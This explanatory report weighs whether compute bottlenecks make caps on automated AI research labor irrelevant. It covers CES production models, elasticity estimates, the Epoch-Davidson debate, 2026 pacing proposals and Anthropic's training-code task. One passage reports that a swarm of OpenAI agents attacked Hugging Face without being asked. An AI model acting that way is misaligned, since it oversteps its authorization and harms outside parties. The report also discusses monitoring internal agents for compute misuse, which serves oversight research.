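# Whether compute bottlenecks make limits on automated AI research labor irrelevant

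## The inputs to AI research and what a labor cap would limit

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power (compute) or by improving the algorithms, data and methods so that the same compute yields more. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. The main inputs to the research that produces it are cognitive labor, which is the thinking, coding and planning done by people or AI systems, and the compute that researchers use for experiments.

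For most of the history of AI research, people did nearly all of the labor. AI systems now do a good deal of it, and some of the people who build those systems want to slow the process down. One way would be a labor cap, which limits how much automated cognitive labor a company may use to develop AI. Researchers disagree about how much a cap would achieve, because it would limit labor but not compute, the other input.

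### One idea, from hypothesis to final training run

A researcher at a large laboratory might suspect that a change to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that weights earlier words when it predicts the next one, would let the model learn as much from less training. At this stage, the idea requires almost nothing but labor. Someone has to read the earlier work, reason about why the change should help, and decide whether to test it before other ideas. An AI system doing this thinking needs chips to run on, but it doesn't run any experiments.

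Then a person writes the code, which can take days in a training system spread over thousands of chips, and a bug can easily make a good idea look bad. This step uses very little compute, just a few short runs to check that nothing crashes. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that a great deal of AI research is software engineering of this sort, which is also what AI systems do best.

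Next, the researcher trains pairs of small models, with and without the change, at several sizes. If the final training run uses 1,000 units of compute and each small run uses 1, twenty small runs use 2% as much compute as the final run. The labor goes into designing the experiments, which includes choosing which sizes to test, what to hold constant, and how to tell a gain from noise. A careful researcher may learn as much from eight runs as a careless one does from twenty, so labor most plainly saves compute at this step.

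However, a gain at a thousandth of full scale can shrink or vanish at full scale, so the laboratory will want a larger test before it uses the change in its main run. One pair of runs at a tenth of the final scale takes 200 units, ten times as much as all the small runs together. People (or agents) watch the runs, restart them when they crash and interpret the results, but most of the expense is compute. An experiment close in scale to the largest current training runs is called a near-frontier experiment, and much of the dispute about labor caps is over how many of these a laboratory needs.

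If the change passes the earlier tests, engineers combine it with many others and start the final run, which takes 1,000 units and lasts weeks or months. The work at this stage is maintaining infrastructure and overseeing the run. Most ideas fail before this stage, and testing them also uses the laboratory's compute.

AI systems could in principle do any of the labor in AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) described a future system that handles the whole cycle on its own, including choosing research questions, designing experiments, and testing and refining new models. This report uses "automated researcher" more broadly, to mean any AI system that does research work a human researcher would otherwise do. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides the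 work of building a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure, oversight of training) and research. Automation could advance at different speeds in the two.

### Three uses of compute

AI laboratories use compute in three ways. Experiment compute, which some papers call research compute, runs small and large tests. Training compute goes into the final training run. Inference compute runs trained models, whether they answer customers' questions or work for the laboratory.

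Automated researchers belong in the last category, which complicates the neat division between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total labor available to a laboratory as

L = H + A·I/c

where H is human labor, I is inference compute, A is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms and c is the compute it takes to run one AI system that can replace a human researcher. The fraction A·I/c is simply the number of copies the laboratory can run. If its chips support 10,000 copies and better algorithms halve the compute that each copy needs, it can run 20,000 on the same chips. Those 20,000 may then find further improvements. When that loop sustains itself, so that software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson thought one plausible,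 though they counted the limit that fixed compute sets on parallel experiments among its two main obstacles. The other was the months it takes to train each new generation of models.

A laboratory could also measure its experiments in more than one way. It could add up its experiment compute, but Whitfill and Wu also consider the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x·K/T, where K is experiment compute, T is training compute and x is how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If K equals T and researchers can't extrapolate, the laboratory can run one full-scale experiment. If tests at a thousandth of the scale are just as informative, x is 1,000 and it can run a thousand. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a laboratory doubles its experiment compute while the compute for its final training runs triples, it has more compute for research but can run a third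 fewer near-frontier experiments.

### The formula that combines labor and compute

Economists commonly combine two inputs with the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". For AI research it reads

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labor, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. F is the weighted average of K^ρ and L^ρ, raised to the power 1/ρ. Doubling both inputs doubles F. The effect of increasing only one input depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

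In a restaurant kitchen, for example, K could be the ovens and L the cooks. Suppose the two have equal weights (γ = ½) and the kitchen starts with one unit of each. It then hires a hundred times as many cooks and buys no ovens.

- With σ near 0, the menu consists of roasts, and every roast takes one oven and one cook. The extra cooks stand idle and output does not change.
- With σ = 0.5, the cooks can help a little, for instance by cutting the meat so that it roasts faster. Output rises to 1.98 times its old level, and no number of cooks could ever bring it to more than 2.
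- With σ = 1, output rises tenfold. Each doubling of the cooks adds about 41%, however many there are already. (The formula breaks down at exactly this value, and economists use its limit, F = K^γ·L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function.)
- With σ = 2, the cooks can switch to salads and stir-fries. Output rises about thirtyfold, and a kitchen with no ovens at all would still serve food.

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps less and less unless the other grows too. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. Researchers can therefore, in principle, estimate σ from what laboratories spend.

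In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort F improves algorithms at the rate θ·A^φ·F^λ, where θ only sets the scale. Proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better if φ is below 1, and easier if φ is above 1. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. A labor cap lowers L and affects algorithmic progress only through F, so σ largely determines how much the cap slows it.

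Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the model treats labor as a single uniform quantity. This crude simplification matters for any cap, because the model doesn't separately represent the difference between many mediocre researchers and a few excellent ones.

### What a labor cap could count

The expression A·I/c suggests several things a regulator might try to limit. The most literal is the number of copies, meaning how many AI agents can work on AI research at once. But a copy that runs ten times as fast does roughly ten times the work, and a copy of a stronger model may do work that no number of weaker copies could. A fixed cap on the number of copies would therefore let the actual labor grow as models became faster or stronger.

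A regulator could instead limit the inference compute that a company spends on AI research. Chips and their running time are physical quantities, which makes them easier to meter than agents. But the same allowance would support more copies every year, because software progress raises A. If algorithms became three times as efficient, it would support three times as many. An inspector would also have to distinguish research from ordinary customer traffic, which may run on the same models and chips. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect internal AI agents that egregiously misuse compute. Those tools would provide some of the monitoring this limit requires, although the recommendation concerns what agents do with compute rather than how much labor they supply.

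The remaining option is to limit the share of research that AI does or leads, which would tie automated labor to human labor. If AI may supply at most half of the labor, a company can use one unit of automated labor for each unit of human labor, so it has to hire people before it can add agents. Companies already publish figures of roughly this kind. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday are counted equally, the AI share is about 76%, and a one-to-one limit would cut total labor roughly in half, from 4.1 workdays to 2. These estimates are doubtful because an agent's workday may not be worth a person's. A limit on the share of research that AI *leads* would be even harder to enforce, because a company could put a person nominally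 in charge.

All of these differ from a cap on training compute, which limits the size of the final run but leaves a company free to seek better software for it. They also differ from a cap on experiment compute, which limits K in the formula but not L. In practice the caps would interact, because chips are largely interchangeable between uses. A company that had to shut down some of its automated researchers could use their chips for experiments, and a company with a cap on experiments could use the spare chips to run more automated researchers.

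### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

The question became practical on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but they did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

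In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the broadcaster KSL.

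The most specific limit on automated research so far came at the end of that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Under this speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Amodei recommended that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

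A waiting period restricts which model may do research and for how long, but it does not cap the amount of research. Older models can keep working during the wait, on as many chips as before. The effect of the wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a laboratory finished one every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of research for about 12% of the time before its successor appeared, and a 90-day wait for about 75%. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This postpones the use of training compute, but does not by itself stop automated researchers from improving the software in the meantime.

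Other proposals from the same weeks would limit what AI research produces instead of its inputs. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they would measure this partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI. None of these proposals sets a maximum quantity of automated research labor. Such a cap is still mostly hypothetical, and the closest proposal to it is the waiting period.

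A cap on automated labor would change little if experiment compute already sets the pace of software progress. But if enough cognitive labor can substitute for experiments, the cap would largely determine how fast AI advances.

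## The view that experiment compute sets the pace, so a cap changes little

The case for this view comes mainly from people who have worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Two of them, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, left to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they are hardly AI skeptics. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, they said they found an intelligence explosion implausible but expected explosive economic growth. Their argument was about whether AI could speed itself up without more hardware, but it also applies to caps on automated research labor.

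### A queue for the same machines

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a week. If its researchers come up with 200, half have to wait, and if automated researchers come up with 20,000, the laboratory can still test only 100. It can pick better ideas from the longer list and make each test less wasteful, but these gains run out. Tom Davidson, a critic of the argument, fairly describes this step in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as the claim that, past a certain point, having more AI systems write code for experiments makes no difference. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more tests than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows.

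A labor cap that cut the list from 20,000 ideas to 2,000 would leave the chips as busy as before. The laboratory would lose only the difference between the best 100 of 20,000 ideas and the best 100 of 2,000. The size of that loss depends on how well researchers can rank ideas before testing them, and it is zero if they can't rank them at all.

People inside the laboratories complain about a shortage of chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the program would move about five times faster with ten times the compute. The magazine concludes that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits the laboratories.

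O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, made a similar argument after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in a year. Engineers with AI tools can write scripts and debug failures in hours instead of days, but they still need cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal tools made researchers twelve times as productive. If that figure is anywhere near right, something other than labor must have limited progress to a doubling. But informal self-reports of productivity are weak evidence, and METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative.

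Erdil and Matthew Barnett put the argument in economic terms in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch had earlier estimated how quickly improvements become harder to find in several kinds of software. Those estimates implied that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett thought it most likely wasn't, because research also needs data from experiments. They pointed out that, of the software fields they had looked at, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year.

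Such a match suggests that experiments matter. As Erdil and Barnett acknowledged, it doesn't show how much research would slow without more of them. The number of AI researchers was also growing at the same time. Erdil and Barnett also observed that programmers had spent years automating their own work, first with software libraries and then with language models, and that science had not sped up dramatically. They wrote this in early 2025, before AI did most of the coding at leading laboratories. The observation mostly shows that programming and the rest of research are complements, and whether labor and compute are complements is a separate question.

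Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, writes that the most important innovations seem to require compute to discover and seem to work only at large scale. He sees no reason to expect software progress to continue at its current rate if compute stops growing. He thinks rapid progress will need more compute and data as well as more cognitive labor, and that simulated researchers in one data center can't provide the compute and data. In his view, the chips would have to come from a whole economy that AI had already sped up.

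He called his arguments "not very strong" and gave a chance of about 10% that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. If his arguments failed, he would put the chance of such a software explosion at about 50%. One of those arguments was that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, so compute accounts for only part of the drop from 50% to 10%.

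Two later analyses reach similarly cautious conclusions through different arguments. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, described a limit that would remain even if chips were added along with every new researcher. A second car factory doubles output, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's discovery, which is worth almost nothing. If much of a laboratory's automated labor is duplicated effort, a cap can remove a good deal of it with little loss of progress.

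### Weak links

Growth economists have a more general version of the argument, in which the weakest link in a chain of tasks limits the productivity of the whole chain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as many tasks combined through a CES function with σ below 1. Either people or machines can do any given task, but no task can replace another. If every task except one became infinitely productive, the remaining task would still keep output finite.

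Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes this constraint severe. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks and machines make nine of them infinitely fast. Output rises to only 2.7 times its old level. Speeding up only one of the ten tasks would barely raise output.

They applied the model to the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. About 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more workers and more capital don't explain, would have disappeared. Better machines soon stop helping if people still do the other tasks at the old speed. The share of income paid for computers follows the same pattern. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously, because the price of computing power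 fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if computers and other inputs are complements.

The two economists then model AI automating research as well as the production of goods. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic.

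Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traced much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links needs some adapting for AI research, because its weak links are tasks done by people, who improve more slowly than machines. In an AI laboratory, the labor has suddenly become fast, and the supposed weak link is the compute used for experiments.

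By Epoch's figures, experiment compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, so experiments become the weakest link only if the supply of automated labor grows faster than that. That may well happen, but the model doesn't show that it will.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests human judgment as another possible bottleneck. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If these decisions set the pace, a cap on automated labor would again change little, and this time extra chips wouldn't help much either. The cap would start to matter once AI systems could make the decisions well. The weak-link argument therefore implies that a cap could be nearly harmless for years and then become important quite abruptly.

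### The comparison with manufacturing

How soon a shortage of experiments stops an acceleration depends on σ, and Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. (Whitfill and Wu attempted one later in 2025, using records from four laboratories.) Erdil and Barnett therefore looked at parts of the economy where economists had measured how well inputs replace each other. Such inputs are often complements, and Erdil and Barnett saw no particular reason to expect AI research to be an exception. Their example was *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), a study of American manufacturing.

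Oberfield and Raval estimated how readily manufacturers replace workers with capital, meaning machines and buildings. They compared plants in the same industry in cities with different wages, using the 1987 Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants. They assumed that capital costs the same everywhere, so a plant in a high-wage city has more reason to use it. Plants facing 10% higher wages used about 5% more capital per unit of labor, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5. The result was similar when they used only wage differences caused by booms in other local industries.

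When wages rise, goods from plants with few workers become relatively cheap and customers buy more of them, so the sector as a whole shifts toward capital even if no individual plant changes. Oberfield and Raval added this effect to the response of individual plants and estimated an elasticity for the whole sector of 0.67 in 1972, 0.71 in 1987 and 0.75 in 2007. They lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7 in the journal version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, published seven years later (Oberfield and Raval 2021).

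Epoch used the figure of 0.7 and concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out before it had made AI even ten times more efficient. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch had derived this, but he reconstructed the reasoning with the CES formula. He gave labor and compute equal weights, took a σ of about 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), held compute fixed and let labor grow without limit. Research effort then reaches at most

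(1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^2.5 ≈ 6

times its starting level. No number of automated researchers, however brilliant, could speed up software progress more than sixfold. At the lower values that Oberfield and Raval published in 2021, the ceiling is between 2 and 5.

The assumption of equal weights matters as much as the elasticity. If ten times the compute would make the Gemini program five times faster, then at the same σ compute carries about 79% of the weight, and unlimited labor could raise the pace by only about 80%. This estimate is weak because the fivefold figure is an offhand guess that probably covers final training runs as well as experiments. Still, it shows how little extra labor could add if one takes the complaints about chips at face value.

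A cap can still slow research even if there is a low ceiling on what more labor can add, because a shortage of either of two complements restricts output. With Davidson's values, a laboratory that starts with labor and compute in balance would slow down by 31% if it lost half of its labor. The slowdown would be only 10% for a laboratory whose labor had already grown a hundredfold on the same chips. The view that a cap changes little therefore requires both that labor and compute are poor substitutes and that laboratories already have more labor than their chips can keep busy. Oberfield and Raval's estimate bears only on the first condition.

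Even on the first, it is an unreliable guide. Using the same method, Oberfield and Raval found elasticities of 0.84 in Chile and Colombia and 1.11 in India. At 1.11 there is no ceiling, so an analyst who used the Indian figure would have reached the opposite conclusion from Epoch's. Oberfield and Raval attribute such differences to how much plants vary. Where some plants rely mostly on machines and others mostly on workers, the sector has more room to shift between them. An AI laboratory would also have more room if some of its research lines needed many chips and others needed mostly thought.

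Davidson also objected that in the data behind typical estimates, the ratio of labor to capital varies only by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would multiply labor by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the CES formula over anything like that range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, not the effect of workers thinking faster or having better ideas, which presumably matters far more in research than on an assembly line. And he found ceilings below 10 implausible in themselves, because abundant labor could get more out of each experiment in so many ways.

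He also argued that most estimates are low because they cover short periods, before firms have had time to reorganize. This objection does not apply to Epoch's example. Oberfield and Raval measured a long-run response, because wage differences between American cities last for decades, and they describe their figure as an upper bound on the short-run one.

The point about extrapolation is strong against forecasts of an explosion, or against claims that one is impossible, but weaker against predictions about a modest cap. A cap that halves a laboratory's labor changes the ratio of labor to compute by a factor of two, which is about the range that the data cover. The more serious worry in that case is that the data come from factories rather than laboratories. Epoch conceded this when it said that the poor quality of the evidence left room for an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

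### The abacus objection

A commenter under Davidson's note applied the same reasoning to a world where AI companies have all their current employees but their only computer is a man with an abacus. With equal weights and a σ of two-thirds, the CES formula limits the gain from unlimited labor to a factor of 4, and it limits the gain from unlimited compute to the same factor because it treats the two inputs alike. An economist in that world could therefore conclude that modern chips, which calculate about 10^16 times faster than the abacus, would speed up AI progress only about fourfold.

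This is absurd, but Davidson didn't think it refuted complementarity. The limit of 4 applies only if labor and compute matter equally at the starting point, and in the abacus world they clearly wouldn't. One more researcher there would add almost nothing without a computer to use. One can check this by running the formula in the other direction. If a present-day laboratory in which the two inputs do matter equally lost all its compute except an abacus, with σ still at two-thirds, its research effort would fall by a factor of about 2.5 × 10^15, and giving back the chips would restore all of it.

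A formula with strong complementarity is therefore compatible with an enormous gain from chips. But the abacus example does show how heavily Epoch's argument depends on its starting point. Davidson defended the assumption that labor and compute start roughly in balance by noting that laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that more of either input would still be useful.

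The commenter's historical argument is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the thirteen years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Labor had grown by perhaps three or four. If the two are in balance now and σ is two-thirds, then in 2012, with a thousandth of today's labor and a hundred-millionth of today's compute, doubling the number of researchers would have sped up research by only about 0.2%. The commenter thought it obvious that more labor would have brought serious returns even three or four years before the comment, when companies had a hundredth of the compute.

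Davidson found this compelling, and it moved him further toward the view that σ in AI research is above about 0.83, where the ceiling on the gain from labor is at least 32 instead of 6. A cap also has more effect at 0.83, where the laboratory with a hundredfold labor force slows down by 19% if it loses half of that force, about twice as much as before.

A different version of the complementarity argument survives the objection. It replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't grown by eight orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that this number had fallen slightly over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the compute available for experiments. He estimated that labor had grown about a hundredfold over the same period, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. Under strong complementarity, changes of that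 size would have made experiments scarcer relative to labor without making additional researchers useless, which seems to be roughly what happened.

But this version also has an odd implication, which another of the commenter's examples illustrates. A company with OpenAI's chips, but whose employees thought ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and whose best researcher was about as good as OpenAI's median one, would probably make much slower progress. By symmetry, a company with much faster and better researchers should make much faster progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better labor stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. An advocate of the experiment version can reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, and that today's laboratories clearly don't. Davidson thought that the slow company would still want more chips,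 if only to let a program search through model designs automatically, and he considered this the strongest argument against the experiment version.

He also objected that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed during a decade when such experiments became rarer, and he saw no sign that it had. The view that a cap changes little is therefore most plausible if useful discoveries require large experiments now, even though they may not have required them when AI models were small.

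## The view that labor can stand in for compute, so a cap matters a great deal

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still learn more from the ones it has. In a note for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson accepts that AI research needs experiments, but he thinks abundant labor could make them more informative, reduce the compute they use, and sometimes replace them. If he is right, a cap on automated labor would remove a laboratory's main way to speed up its research without more chips.

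The most detailed account of how this might work is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply labor by 900 while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They still guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI would progress 2 to 20 times faster.

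### Where the savings come from

The largest savings may come from choosing better experiments. If better judgment raises the number of useful ideas from 5 in every 100 tested to 10, a laboratory gains as much as it would from doubling its chips. One of the five researchers suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so an AI system that picked more of those few could save a lot of compute. It could also read the entire research literature before choosing, which no person can do.

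Another of the five researchers thought that people already choose experiments well. In this researcher's view, past experiments are a poor guide to new ones, and noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose.

Anthropic has tested its models on a small version of this skill. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had started on what turned out to be a detour, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best April 2026 model's suggestion 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Since a laboratory doesn't know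 in advance which decisions are bad, using the models' suggestions could have corrected some bad decisions but would also have replaced many good ones.

A reader of Davidson's note objected that researchers acquire this judgment by running experiments, so it depends on compute too, and that it goes out of date as a field moves on. Davidson replied that AI copies can pool their experience. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see 10 of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000.

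Labor can also save compute after an experiment has started. If 80% of runs fail and someone spots and stops each failure a quarter of the way through, the laboratory saves 60% of its compute and can start two and a half times as many runs. AI systems could watch every run around the clock. But even if they spotted every failure instantly, they could save only the 80% of compute that goes into failed runs. They would also stop some runs that would have succeeded, because a method that learns slowly at first sometimes ends up ahead. And since people presumably watch the largest runs closely already, much of the saving would be on the smaller ones.

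The same is true of catching bugs before launch. Laboratories usually try new code at a small scale first, so the five researchers thought that large experiments lose little time to coding errors. The gain would be bigger in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and the code tends to have more bugs. One researcher also counted as bugs experiments that work perfectly but address a misguided question, and thought that avoiding all bugs in this broader sense would save a lot. But once no run is wasted on a mistake, adding more checkers saves nothing further.

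How much a laboratory learns from a run depends on the experiment's design and analysis. Suppose a change improves a model's score by 0.5%, but scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1% between runs. A researcher would need about 32 runs of each version before the gain was twice its standard error. If training both versions on the same data in the same order removes three-quarters of the variance in the difference, 8 runs of each are enough. Careful researchers already use such methods, and automated ones could use them in every experiment. They could also work out the smallest scale at which a test is still informative, although this won't help with methods that only work in large models. Eventually the analysis is as good as the data allow, and the only way to learn more is to run more experiments.

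Some research needs few large experiments. One example is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or split a task among several copies. Another is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of a laboratory's compute, and one of the five researchers thought a shortage of talent holds it back more than a shortage of chips. Another researcher imagined organizing many AI systems into a bureaucracy that could produce better work than any of them could alone, then training the next model on that work.

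Davidson argues from cases like these that a laboratory may have several routes to better AI and need only one to work, so the compute objection succeeds only if every route runs short of compute. He expects AI systems to reorganize research around whichever route makes the best use of their labor, perhaps in days or weeks rather than the years or decades an industry might need.

The skeptic's best reply is that even the methods that seem to need little compute still depend on it. AI systems that write training data use inference compute, and the next model still needs a training run. Scaffolding and fine-tuning start from a model that was already expensive to train, and nobody has shown how much progress they can produce without a better one.

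The combined effect of these savings is hard to estimate. Some overlap, because a laboratory that never starts a bad experiment gains nothing from stopping it early. But savings that don't overlap multiply, so six that each made compute go 30% further would together make it go nearly five times as far. The guess of 2 to 20 doesn't settle much either, because if labor and compute have equal weights in the CES formula, it is compatible with any σ from 0.5 to about 0.93. That range includes both Epoch's figure of 0.7 and part of the range Davidson prefers. The interviewers also found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and considered them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress.

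### Anthropic's training-code task

Writing faster training code is the most direct way to substitute labor for compute. If a program trains the same model in half the time, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. There are at least some measurements of such speedups.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites the code and times it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

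Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training. The gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and this one evidently left a lot. The code for a frontier training run probably leaves much less, because engineers have strong reasons to optimize it. One researcher interviewed in 2024 said that laboratories already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. In a July proposal for a new measure of AI research ability, METR (2026) preferred to test AI systems on problems that people had already optimized extensively, because the results are easier to relate to real-world usefulness.

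Comparing the models with each other and with the human researcher is more informative, because they all start from the same code. In these comparisons, it took AI systems less than a year to go from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it on work that directly saves compute. A cap on automated labor would restrict this kind of work. But the savings are finite, because no rewriting can make a program run faster than the chips allow.

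Even if a laboratory could make all its training code 52 times as fast, its research would speed up by much less. Suppose that running experiments takes 60% of the time between an idea and a result, and that thinking, coding and discussion take the other 40%. If the experiments ran 52 times as fast and nothing else changed, the laboratory would get its results only 2.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this weak-link argument Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into such a limit, because human code review became a bottleneck when Claude began to write most of the code, and employees now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

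A less strict version of the rule allows some substitution between tasks. METR (2026) considered a Cobb-Douglas formula in an analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. The formula combines code with everything else researchers produce, and weights code by the share of time they spend on it. Under this formula, if researchers spend half their time coding and produce ten times as much code, the value of their research grows by a factor of about 3.2.

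The task also didn't require Claude to decide what was worth trying, which is the hardest part of research to automate. People had already chosen the program, the goal and the measure of success.

### More researchers and better researchers

To show how much the quality of labor matters, Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Adding more median researchers might never achieve that speedup, because many of them would have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Even Trammell, whose analysis for Epoch AI stressed how little a duplicate research team adds, treats greater intelligence in each AI system as a separate way to speed up research.

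The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, built this distinction into its model of AI progress, which it described in December 2025 in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model divides research labor into coding, which gets experiments written and running, and "research taste", which covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A CES function combines coding labor with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, or roughly how much experimental work the laboratory gets done. These two inputs are mild complements, with a σ of about 0.87, so faster coding helps less and less as chips run short. Taste then multiplies the result:

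research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. A laboratory that made every decision that well would get 3.7 times as much research effort as a median one from the same chips and code. The model sets a separate upper limit on taste but assumes that a shortage of compute doesn't make taste less valuable. Much of the disagreement with the skeptics is about this strong assumption. If researchers with few experiments soon run out of useful things to decide, taste belongs inside the CES function with the rest of the labor.

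The forecasters use the model to test whether better taste could drive an explosion by itself, without better coding or more compute. AI systems with better taste would build AI systems with even better taste, but new improvements also get harder to find. In 38% of their simulations, taste improves fast enough for each doubling of research speed to take less time than the last. With the median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

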